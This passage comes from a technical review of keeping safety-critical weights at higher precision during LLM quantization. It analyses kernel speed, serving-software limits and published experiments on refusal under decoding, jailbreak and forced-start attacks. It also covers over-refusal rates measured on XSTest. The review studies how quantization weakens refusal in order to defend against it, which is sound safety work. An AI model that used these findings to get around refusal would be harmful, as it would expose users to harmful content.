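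Keeping whole matrices at higher precision requires almost no new code, because the program can call a 4-bit kernel for one matrix and an 8- or 16-bit kernel for another. Han tested two such mixtures on the B200, one with attention at 2 bits and the feed-forward parts at 4, and the other with the reverse. They took 86% and 83% of the 16-bit model's time per token, while copies with every matrix at 2, 3 or 4 bits took 84% to 86%, so mixing precisions between matrices did not clearly slow the model. The 2-bit copies wrote unusable text, but this does not affect the speed comparison.

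Tasfia, Masum and colleagues (2026), in *DAIQUIRI*, got a similar result with whole layers. They stored some layers of Llama-3.2-1B in 3 bits and the others in 2, for an average of 2.6 bits. On prompts from Wikipedia text, an Nvidia TITAN RTX took 6.0 seconds per prompt with the 2-bit copy, 7.5 with the mixture and 9.0 with the 3-bit copy. A newer Blackwell GPU took 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 seconds. On both GPUs, the mixture was slightly faster than its average bit width would suggest.

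### SFMP: one kernel for blocks of different precision

SFMP shows that mixing precisions within a matrix can be fast. It gives each block of 512 × 128 weights its own bit-width. A normal kernel would need separate code to unpack 2-, 3- and 4-bit blocks, but SFMP's kernel avoids unpacking by splitting the stored integers into single bits.

Suppose four stored weights are 9, 7, 6 and 3, and their activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The exact result is 9 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 53. In binary, the weights are 1001, 0111, 0110 and 0011. The kernel can handle one binary digit at a time, adding the activations of the weights that have a 1 in that position.

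| Binary digit | Digits of 9, 7, 6, 3 | Sum of matching activations | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Third | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Highest | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The results add up to 53. SFMP saves time by calculating the possible sums in advance. It takes the activations in groups of eight and stores a sum for each of the 256 possible patterns of eight binary digits in a table in the GPU's fast memory. The kernel then uses eight binary digits of weight data directly as an index into the table, which it reuses for hundreds of outputs. The real kernel subtracts an activation when its digit is 0 instead of leaving it out. Half of the sums are then the negatives of the other half, so the kernel calculates only 128.

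A 2-bit block needs two passes through this procedure and a 4-bit block needs four, using the same code. The 4-bit blocks take longer but delay the rest only briefly, because each processor on the GPU starts a new piece of work as soon as it finishes one. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is split into 512 pieces, which an A100 shares among 108 processors.

Nie and colleagues measured the speed of generating 128 tokens for a single request, at an average of 4 bits per weight. The table gives tokens per second. ExLlama and TensorRT-LLM are established programs with fast kernels for uniform 4-bit weights.

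| GPU and model | 16-bit | ExLlama | TensorRT-LLM | SFMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 114 | 143 | 150 |
| A100, Llama-3.1-70B | Does not fit | 28 | 32 | 35 |

SFMP was 5% to 9% faster than TensorRT-LLM, so a program that supports blocks of different precision need not be slower than a good uniform one. SFMP's advantage may come from its use of lookup tables. AnyBCQ also uses them, so comparing SFMP with AnyBCQ is a fairer test of how much mixing precisions slows a program. On an A100, SFMP's kernel took at most 4% longer than AnyBCQ's for the same matrix and number of bits. Reordering the activations slowed generation by at most another 5%.

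These figures don't carry over directly to hybrid-precision protection, because Nie and colleagues used only blocks of 2, 3 and 4 bits. An 8-bit block would presumably need eight passes and so take twice as long as a 4-bit one. Ordinary 16-bit weights would need a separate kernel, because they are floating-point numbers, which this procedure can't split into binary digits in the same way. That is another reason to protect weights at 8 bits rather than 16.

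### MicroMix: channels in microscaling formats

SFMP is designed for generating one reply at a time. MicroMix is aimed mainly at speeding up the arithmetic, and mixes 4-, 6- and 8-bit channels on Blackwell GPUs. It uses microscaling formats, in which each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale that is a power of two. Blackwell's arithmetic units apply this scale as part of the multiplication, whereas older methods for 4-bit integers need extra steps on slower parts of the chip.

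Before deployment, the software runs calibration data through the model and sorts the channels of each matrix by the average size of their activations. It assigns the channels with the smallest activations to 4 bits, the next to 6 and the largest to 8, in proportions that vary by matrix, and arranges the weights in the same order. While the model runs, one kernel reorders and quantizes the activations. The GPU then performs a separate multiplication for each format and adds the results in a 16-bit output.

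Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MicroMix*, report several kinds of speed-up:

| Task | GPU | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix multiplication | RTX 5090 | TensorRT, 16-bit | 2.29 to 3.38 times |
| One matrix multiplication | RTX 5070 Ti laptop | TensorRT, 16-bit | 2.45 to 2.93 times |
| Processing 8 prompts of 2,048 tokens | RTX 5090 | Hugging Face, 16-bit | About 2.0 times |
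| Processing 12 prompts of 2,048 tokens | RTX 5090 | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 1.80 to 1.84 times |
| Generating text | RTX PRO 6000 | Atom, mostly 4-bit | 1.82 to 3.02 times |

The prompt tests used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The bitsandbytes library uses LLM.int8(), so the fourth row shows how much faster channel mixing has become since 2022. The comparison with Atom is less informative about mixing. Atom's integer kernels can't use Blackwell's 4-bit floating-point units, so much of MicroMix's advantage over Atom probably comes from the number format.

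Reordering and quantizing the activations took 8% of the kernel's time for 128 tokens and 17% for 2,048. A uniform 4-bit method that quantizes activations would also do part of this work, so mixing precisions accounts for only part of that time.

The average number of bits can have little effect on speed when a model mostly processes prompts. In another test, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B with different mixtures on five sets of questions. Raising the average by 34%, from 4.48 to 6.01 bits, lengthened the run by only 4%, from 5 minutes 37 seconds to 5 minutes 50 seconds. Generating long replies for one user should slow down more, because the GPU would have to read the additional bytes for every token.

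Quantizing activations can slow text generation when serving one user. *Disaggregated Quantization* (2026) compared two versions of a 4-bit Blackwell format on the DGX Spark. The version that left activations at 16 bits generated text faster for a single user because it skipped the quantization step and used a kernel designed for 4-bit weights alone. The best format for processing a prompt may therefore not be the best for generating the reply.

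### Estimating the cost of protecting refusal

SFMP, MicroMix and CMPQ all choose weights for their importance to general ability, so their measured speeds are only indirect evidence of how fast a model would run with its refusal weights protected. They still allow rough estimates, because a kernel's speed depends on how many weights are protected and how they are laid out, not on why they were chosen. These estimates remain inferences until somebody times a model quantized to protect safety-critical weights.

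If refusal depended on very few neurons, the arrangement of the weights in memory would affect speed more than the extra bytes would. Herring and colleagues selected so few neurons that keeping them at 16 bits would lengthen the minimum time per token by only 0.2%. Reordering activations at run time could slow inference by several per cent, as it did in SFMP, so it would be better to rearrange the weights in advance.

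When a large fraction of the weights is protected, the number of bytes matters more. A copy with 60% of its weights at 16 bits needs at least 11.2 ms at 1 TB per second, whatever the layout. Uniform 8-bit storage needs 8.0 ms and can use existing kernels. Protecting the same 60% at 8 bits lowers the minimum to 6.4 ms. If the layout needs a mask, the minimum is 7.4 ms, and decoding the mask could easily erase the remaining 0.6 ms advantage over uniform 8-bit storage.

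### What serving software accepts

Without a new kernel, precision can vary only between units that existing software supports. Both llama.cpp and MLX can vary it from one matrix to another. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, has a setting, QuantConfig, that assigns number formats at different levels of the model. *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization via Performance Maximization* (2026) used QuantConfig to give the layers of Gemma 3 1B different precisions.

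vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, is more restrictive. Han found that version 0.29.0 accepts only one precision for each fused module, a group of matrices that the program multiplies in a single step. It fuses the query, key and value matrices of a layer into one module and the first two feed-forward matrices into another. When Han stored a query matrix in 4 bits and the matching key and value matrices in 8, vLLM refused to load the file. It did accept different precisions in different modules. Han's best copy used a 4-bit format for 98 modules and 8 bits for the other 46 and the output matrix, and took 6% less time per token than the 16-bit model.

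This limits how closely a hybrid can follow a ranking of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fused query, key and value module has six times as many weights as the value matrix alone. Following llama.cpp's rule of giving extra bits to value matrices would therefore take six times as much additional memory in vLLM. The down matrix is a separate module, so protecting it takes the same additional memory in both programs.

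## Tests of keeping safety-critical weights at 16 bits

Two experiments, by Chen and colleagues in 2025 and Al Hakim and colleagues in 2026, directly measured whether a 4-bit model refuses more reliably when its safety-critical weights stay at 16 bits. In both, the protected copies generally fulfilled fewer harmful requests than ordinary 4-bit copies. Neither experiment shows that the choice of weights was the reason, and rounding alone cannot explain some of the results.

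### Q-resafe without training

Q-resafe normally repairs a quantized model by training it further, but Chen and colleagues left out the training for one comparison. They ranked the weights of the 16-bit model by SNIP score, kept the top-ranked ones at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4 bits. They then applied the same decoding attack as in their AWQ tests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

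| Decoding setting | Llama, 16-bit | Llama, AWQ | Llama, hybrid | Gemma, 16-bit | Gemma, AWQ | Gemma, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 26.4 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 23.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 10.9 |
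| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 42.4 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 17.9 | 11.1 |

The hybrid's ASR is within 1.3 points of the original's in every row, so the hybrid avoids at least 87% of the increase seen with AWQ. The text of the paper understates that increase. The "up to" 7.3 points for Llama and 5.8 for Gemma in the text are the differences at temperature 0.95, but the largest differences in the table are 17.3 points for Llama and 7.5 for Gemma.

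Chen and colleagues do not state what share of the weights they protected in this test. Their default is 60%. At that share, the hybrid version of Llama-2-7B-Chat would take about 8.8 GB, compared with 12.6 GB for the original and about 6.3 GB for a uniform 8-bit copy. The 3.5 GB they list for 4-bit Q-resafe is for the trained version. They also tried shares from 20% to 100%, but only with training.

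The 8-bit results cast doubt on the whole comparison. The 8-bit AWQ copies were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, although their rounding errors are far smaller. But the 8-bit hybrid of Llama had an attack success rate 0.4 to 4.4 points below the original's.

Most of the increase that the hybrid appears to reverse therefore probably has another cause, such as the software that ran the AWQ copies or how that software formatted the prompts. If the hybrids ran in the same software as the original model, they would match its results whichever weights they kept at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues name PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers as their main frameworks but do not describe how they stored or ran the hybrids.

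The 4-bit hybrid also matches the original more closely than one would expect from models that pick their words at random. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit model twice with random sampling, the judge's label changed on 15% to 19% of prompts. If Chen and colleagues ran each of the 520 AdvBench requests once, changes at that rate would typically make two runs of one model differ by about 2 points. For Llama, the six differences between the hybrid and the original average 0.5 points. Chen and colleagues may have averaged several runs, which would reduce the noise, or the close match may be partly luck.

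Protection had little effect on general ability. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older model, the 16-bit Llama scored 71.4%, the 4-bit AWQ copy 69.4% and the hybrid 69.6%. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. Another table in the paper lists the AWQ copy at 68.4%, apparently because its 4- and 8-bit scores are swapped.

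### Critical Weight Protection on three models

Al Hakim and colleagues tested their method more widely, on AWQ copies of three models, keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits.

The next table gives the main results in per cent. The first two columns are attack success rates, where lower is safer. For each of the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the team judged the worst reply from 49 decoding settings. The last three columns give the share of safe replies on MultiJail, where higher is safer.

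| Model | Copy | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16-bit | 5.4 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| | AWQ | 8.0 | 8.7 | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| | Protected | 6.6 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | AWQ | 6.0 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| | Protected | 4.3 | 7.3 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16-bit | 3.2 | 12.7 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
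| | AWQ | 3.6 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| | Protected | 3.3 | 10.0 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that protection makes models safer than standard AWQ and often safer than the originals. The protected copy is safer than the 16-bit original in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but this is a reason to doubt the explanation. The method changes weights only by rounding them, without any training. Protection only makes the copy more like the original, so the copy's behaviour should become more like the original's too. Gemma's result on HEx-PHI fits this expectation, since AWQ lowered the ASR slightly, to 8.7%, and protection brought it back to 9.3%.

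The problem is clearer in the table below, which averages the absolute difference from the 16-bit model over the 15 comparisons. The table also includes the two dynamic 8-bit methods, which Al Hakim and colleagues ran on the same tests.

| Copy | Bits per weight, before overhead | Average difference (points) | Without Llama's Korean and Arabic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Protected AWQ | 11.2 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
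| FP8 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

By this measure, protection moved the models further from their originals than AWQ alone did, even excluding the two most extreme results. The 8-bit copies stayed closest to the originals and use less memory than the protected copies. Someone who only wants a low ASR might still prefer the protected copies, but would need to know why they are safer before relying on the effect.

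The paper's appendix does not give the memory use or speed of the protected copies, although Al Hakim and colleagues say the method retains efficiency.

### Safer than the original in Korean and Arabic

Llama's Korean result is the hardest to explain. The share of safe replies was 15.2% for the original, 9.6% for the AWQ copy and 66.1% for the protected copy. The protected copy's rise of 51 points over the original is too large to be chance, because the original's score had a standard deviation of only 6.4 points between runs.

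The shares of invalid replies make the result even stranger. The judge labels a reply invalid if it is not a natural sentence or does not address the request. In Korean, 58.1% of the original's replies were invalid and 26.3% were unsafe. The AWQ copy's invalid share was 67.6%. The appendix does not give these shares for the protected copy, 66.1% of whose replies were safe. If every unsafe reply from the original had become safe, the safe share would have risen only to about 42%. So for at least 24% of all requests, the protected copy must have given a safe reply where the original gave an invalid one. In Arabic, the figure is at least 35%.

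Restoring weights to their original values cannot by itself make a model write better Korean than the original did, so something else must have changed. There are several possible explanations.

The runs may have differed in their set-up, such as the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A wrong template can make a model produce nonsense. The original model's output was unstable, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points between runs in its share of invalid Korean replies. It also did worse on AlpacaEval than four of its five ordinary quantized copies (66.8% against 72.1% for AWQ), which is odd because they were made from it. Running every copy in the same program on identical input would test this explanation. Kaya did this when comparing copies in llama.cpp, sending each prompt as a list of token numbers and checking that the program received all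 of them.

The hybrid may also contain an error in how it combines 16-bit and 4-bit weights. If the software restored an original weight without multiplying it by AWQ's scaling factor, that weight would have too little influence on the output. Two runs could detect such a mistake. The method should reproduce the AWQ copy exactly when it protects no weights, and it should reproduce the original when it protects all of them.

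Another possibility is that the protected copy refuses more often. Under the judge's instructions, any refusal counts as safe, so a stock refusal would probably pass, perhaps even in English. A model that answered most Korean requests this way would give fewer invalid replies and more safe ones without having learned any Korean. The protected Llama does not seem to refuse ordinary English instructions, since it scored 74.4% on AlpacaEval, the highest of all the Llama copies, but that test has no Korean or Arabic prompts. Testing it on harmless questions in both languages would show whether it refuses those too. Counting the languages it replies in would also help. Even if it does refuse more, it would still be unclear why.

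The remaining rounding errors might push the model towards refusal. Errors in the protected and unprotected weights can have opposite effects on refusal, which partly cancel in an ordinary 4-bit copy. Protecting one set would then leave the other set's effect uncancelled. Rounding can make a model refuse more, as in Kaya's study, where the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often than the original. Someone could test this explanation by reversing the sign of every remaining error and checking whether the change in refusal also reverses. But the explanation would have to account for a far larger change than the one Kaya measured, and for the drop in invalid replies.

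Finally, the judging or the table may contain a mistake. The protected copies of Llama and Qwen have the same share of safe Arabic replies, 89.101%. Each figure is an average over 945 replies, so the match could be a coincidence, and it would not explain the Korean result. Giving all the replies to one judge in random order, without saying which copy wrote them, would show whether there was a mistake.

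### Fewer protected weights and a different score

Al Hakim and colleagues also varied the protected fraction k and compared their contrastive score with SNIP, the score that Chen and colleagues used. They ran these tests only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, k = 0 is the ordinary AWQ copy and k = 1 is the 16-bit original. SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, measures accuracy, so higher is better there.

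| k | Do-Not-Answer ASR, contrastive | Do-Not-Answer ASR, SNIP | HEx-PHI ASR, contrastive | HEx-PHI ASR, SNIP | SafetyBench, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 73.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 75.7 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 76.5 |

AWQ had not raised Llama's ASR on either of these tests, so there was no damage for protection to repair. The small differences between values of k therefore don't support Al Hakim and colleagues' inference that protecting fewer weights works nearly as well. The Korean and Arabic tests did show damage, but they include only k = 0.6.

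The pattern across the table is also hard to explain by rounding error, which shrinks as k rises from 0 to 1. The Do-Not-Answer ASR is about 6% at both ends but lower at every value in between. On SafetyBench, protecting 20% of the weights lowered accuracy by 2 points compared with protecting none, a drop too large to be chance with more than 11,000 questions. Both results suggest that the hybrid differs from ordinary AWQ in some way besides the protected weights, such as how it rounds the others.

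The factor β in the contrastive score made little difference. With β at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the ASR on Do-Not-Answer was between 4.3% and 5.6% for all values of k. It was lowest at the setting used in the main experiments, k = 0.6 and β = 1. At k = 0.2, all four fairness results are the same to the last digit for β = 0.5 and β = 1.5 but different for β = 1, so this part of the table may contain a copying error.

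For refusal, neither score is clearly better. SNIP gave a lower ASR on Do-Not-Answer at every k, while the contrastive score gave a lower ASR on HEx-PHI, by three requests out of 300 at k = 0.6 and 0.4 and by eight at k = 0.2. Al Hakim and colleagues report that their contrastive score does better overall, mainly because of its fairness results. The comparison is uneven because their score also chooses weights for fairness, which leaves fewer for refusal.

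The hybrids made with either score had a lower Do-Not-Answer ASR than both the original model and the AWQ copy, which is more revealing. SNIP and the contrastive score can rank the same weights very differently, so this unexpected effect may come from something else the hybrids share. If so, keeping a random selection of weights at 16 bits would also lower the ASR.

Another test used GPTQ instead of AWQ on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. GPTQ had raised the ASR on HEx-PHI from 12.7% to 15.0%, and protection lowered it to 13.7%. This partial recovery is a more plausible result, but the improvement amounts to only four requests. The team did not try protection on the GPTQ copy of Llama, whose safe replies in Arabic had fallen by half. That would have been a much better test of whether protection can repair real damage.

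### Controls that the tests lack

The most important missing control is to restore an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Under the approximation used for the rounding score, restoring a random 60% of the weights would on average undo 60% of the change rounding made to the refusal margin. Kaya's results give some support to this approximation, because the change in refusal grew roughly in proportion to the size of the rounding errors.

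Individual random selections would vary widely around that average, because the remaining change has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or 49%, of the typical change that rounding causes. A random selection could remove nearly all of the damage by luck. If Chen and colleagues protected 60% of the weights, the recovery of at least 87% in their test is within one standard deviation of the average for a random selection. Their six decoding settings all use the same protected weights, so they are not six independent tests.

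A good comparison would thus need several random selections, each with as many weights in every matrix as the safety-critical selection. Kaya made six controls for each of two models by adding random errors as large as the rounding errors. For Llama-3.2-3B, the controls changed compliance with jailbreaks by −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a result based on only one would have depended heavily on which one was used.

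The damage from quantization must also be large enough to measure. If quantization raises the ASR by only 4 points and a random selection removes 60% of the increase, the best possible selection can lower the ASR by only 1.6 points more. Detecting that difference reliably would take several thousand prompts.

Neither team compared its hybrid with a uniformly quantized model of the same size. Al Hakim and colleagues tested 8-bit copies, but their tables compare the protected models only with AWQ and the original. A hybrid with k = 0.2 averages 6.4 bits per weight, so a uniform 6-bit copy would be closest in size, but neither team made one. Chen and colleagues compared their hybrid with only one 8-bit copy, made with AWQ, and rounding can hardly explain that copy's high ASR.

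Neither team used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal is another gap. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often several small models refuse the safe prompts in XSTest. Quantization to 4 bits raised the rate by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average over all the models barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits. No model changed significantly at 8 bits.

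Neither team used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompts to the copy under attack. The decoding attacks use the same fixed list of settings for every copy. Al Hakim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Damage can show up in one test and not in another. Kaya found that the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with jailbreak prompts no more often than the original. But when the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the copy continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original.

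There is also little evidence on protected fractions small enough to save memory compared with uniform 8-bit storage. Of the fractions tested without further training, only k = 0.2 could save memory, and it was tested on only one model, using tests in which ordinary AWQ had not weakened refusal. Neither team tried protecting 1% of the weights or less, although in some studies the neurons that control refusal fall within that range.

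*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes a related experiment that protects a much smaller part of a model, in the KV cache rather than the weights. The experiment reduced the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and measured how often refusals changed. The most sensitive layer was the first in Qwen-2.5-7B but much deeper in some other models. The plan for Qwen keeps the cache of only the first two layers at 16 bits, while the plan for Phi-3.5-mini keeps that of the first 15. Because the cache stores activations, these results do not show which weights need protection, but they suggest that a fraction large enough for one model could be too small for another.

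## Whether the damage to refusal lies in the protected weights

Hybrid-precision protection can help only to the extent that rounding the weights it keeps at 16 bits would have damaged refusal. The two direct tests measured only the finished quantized models, so they didn't check this. Other researchers have studied what rounding changes inside a model, and whether errors of the same size in a different pattern affect refusal in the same way. Their results give little support to the idea that the damage comes from a small set of weights that a score can identify in advance, but they don't rule it out.

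### Safety neurons in safe and dangerous copies

The best evidence for the idea comes from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, the audit that found nine copies with good quality and badly weakened refusal. Its author also examined the internals of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. In each layer studied, they selected the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in the 16-bit original. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

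But the gap in error between safety neurons and other neurons was about the same in copies whose refusal had collapsed as in copies that still refused normally. Two other internal measures, the model's uncertainty about its first token and the calibration of its confidence, were no better at distinguishing the two groups.

The excess error is also modest. The selected neurons make up 5% of the total and have 1.39 times the error of the others, so they account for about 7% of the error, or 9% if the ratio compares error sizes and the errors are squared before summing. Under the first-order approximation used earlier for the rounding score, protecting these neurons would remove half of the variance in the refusal margin only if their squared gradients were 10 to 14 times those of the other neurons. The audit did not measure gradients. It also selected the neurons only by their response to harmful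 prompts, which does not show that they cause refusal.

### The refusal direction survives

Researchers can also look for internal damage by comparing the refusal direction before and after quantization. They find this direction by averaging a layer's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing the direction from the activations of many chat models makes them comply with harmful requests, while adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

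Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They repeated the calculation after quantizing the models with LLM.int8() and AWQ and, separately, after pruning half of the weights. The cosine similarity between the original and recalculated directions (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was between 0.990 and 0.996 for the quantized copies and between 0.34 and 0.90 for the pruned ones. Quantization also left the most effective direction at the same layer and token position, whereas pruning usually moved it.

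Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because quantization keeps the original refusal mechanism. But they measured attack success only for the original and pruned models, so they did not show that their quantized copies still refused. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, the similarity was above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, yet the refusal rate of the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points.

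A model can fail to refuse even when the direction survives, because the direction is the difference between two averages. It does not show how far along the direction a particular prompt lies, or whether later layers turn that position into a refusal.

A model's internal signals can also change without affecting its behaviour. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) estimated which words a model was most ready to use just before it began its reply. They counted words about danger or refusal, and calculated how often a harmful prompt produced more of them than a harmless prompt that sounded alarming. Quantization to 8 bits changed this measure by at most 0.011 across six models. At 4 bits, it fell clearly only in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.895 to 0.854.

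Words of compliance shifted more. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, 4-bit quantization raised the corresponding measure for these words by 0.04 to 0.05, so they became relatively more common on harmful prompts. Yet the share of harmful replies did not rise in any of the three. It fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in the smallest model and from 6.7% to 5.4% in the largest, and stayed at 4.8% in the other.

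### Kaya's paired comparison

Internal measures don't reliably predict refusal, so answering the question requires changing the weights and observing the replies. Kaya did this most carefully, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Kaya gave each original and each quantized copy the same prompts and measured the difference between their compliance rates, called the shift.

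The study includes an 8-bit copy of each model as a control, because rounding at 8 bits should be too fine to matter. These copies worded most of their replies differently from the originals. When the test supplied the beginning of the reply, the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. But the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the overall rates shifted by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points. A changed reply to one prompt is therefore weak evidence of damage, which should be judged by the shift in the overall rate.

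The forced-start test supplies the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measures how often the model continues the reply. In the free-start test, the model receives 400 jailbreak prompts and writes its own opening. The table shows the shifts at 4-bit precision, in points, and positive numbers mean more compliance.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
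| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's result is the better supported of the two because Kaya first saw it on 200 other prompts, where the shift was −14.5 points, and then confirmed it on the 400. Qwen3-4B's shift was +10.0 on the same 200 prompts but only +3.8 on the 400. The two copies of Llama differed on 67 prompts, of which the original alone complied with 54 and the 4-bit copy alone with 13.

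The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is less certain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy wrote each reply. These labels give a shift of +19.4 points for this model, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge's labels and Kaya's differ mainly on replies that the test cut off after 128 tokens, which happened to 85% of the 4-bit copy's replies. The judge tended to look for harmful content already in the text, whereas Kaya counted a reply as compliant if it had clearly started to provide such content. Both sets of labels show that the 4-bit copy became more compliant, but the human labels come from one person and the judge's figure is more precise.

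### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

A shift after rounding might occur because refusal is so delicate that any disturbance of that size pushes the model the same way, or because the particular pattern of errors matters. To tell these explanations apart, Kaya built 16-bit models with artificial errors. For every quantized matrix, let W be the original weights and E the rounding errors, so that the 4-bit copy has the weights W + E.

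- A 16-bit model with the weights W + E checks whether the 4-bit software causes the shift. If it does, this model should behave like the original.
- The mirrored model, W − E, reverses every error. A model that reacts only to the size of a disturbance should shift the same way as before.
- Shuffled models keep the same error values in each group of 64 weights but move them to different weights, which tests whether their exact positions matter.
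- Gaussian models replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size in each row of the matrix, so none of the original pattern remains.
- Scaled models add half or twice the real errors. They test whether the shift grows steadily or appears only beyond some threshold.

The next table gives the shifts for the two models and tests in which quantization had a clear effect.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
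|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors, stored at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The software is not the cause, since the real errors produce nearly the same shifts at 16 bits. The size of the errors alone can't be the main explanation either, because the six random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. The mirrored shifts are too small to be significant by themselves, but they have the opposite sign and differ clearly from the real ones. Size may still play a part in Llama, because its shuffled versions average −4.8 points and up to a third of the real shift does not reverse when the errors are mirrored.

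This is roughly what the first-order approximation predicts. If the change in the refusal margin is a sum of gradients times errors, then flipping the sign of the errors flips the sign of the change, halving the errors halves it, and random errors produce no change on average.

Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", meaning that each depends on the particular errors in that copy. Rounding need not damage refusal more than random noise does. Llama's random versions have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the shift from rounding is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is 2.8. Six versions give only a rough estimate of the spread, but Llama's 4-bit copy could be an unlucky draw from the errors that any disturbance of that size might produce.

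These models also don't show where the damage is. Each one changes all the quantized matrices at once, and a sum would reverse and scale in the same way whether it was dominated by a few large terms or made up of millions of small ones.

Kaya also measured how far each prompt lay along the refusal direction just before the model replied. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real errors moved prompts away from refusal, and larger errors moved them further. The mirrored errors moved them slightly towards it. However, one Gaussian version and one other 4-bit format moved prompts almost as far from refusal as the real errors did, without making the model more compliant. In the free start, the 4-bit copy moved them even further, yet its compliance did not rise. In Llama, doubling the errors produced the largest drop in compliance but moved prompts away from refusal. Position along the direction is therefore a poor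 guide to behaviour, even when measured prompt by prompt.

### More bits did not always help

In the forced-start results for Qwen2.5-3B, copies with more bits per weight don't always have smaller shifts, though they should if extra precision protected refusal wherever it was applied. The loss column shows how much less probability a copy assigns to the original's replies to harmless prompts, so it measures general damage.

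| 4-bit format | Bits per weight | Increase in loss per token | Shift in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| MLX default, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| MLX mixed 4/6 | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| MLX, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
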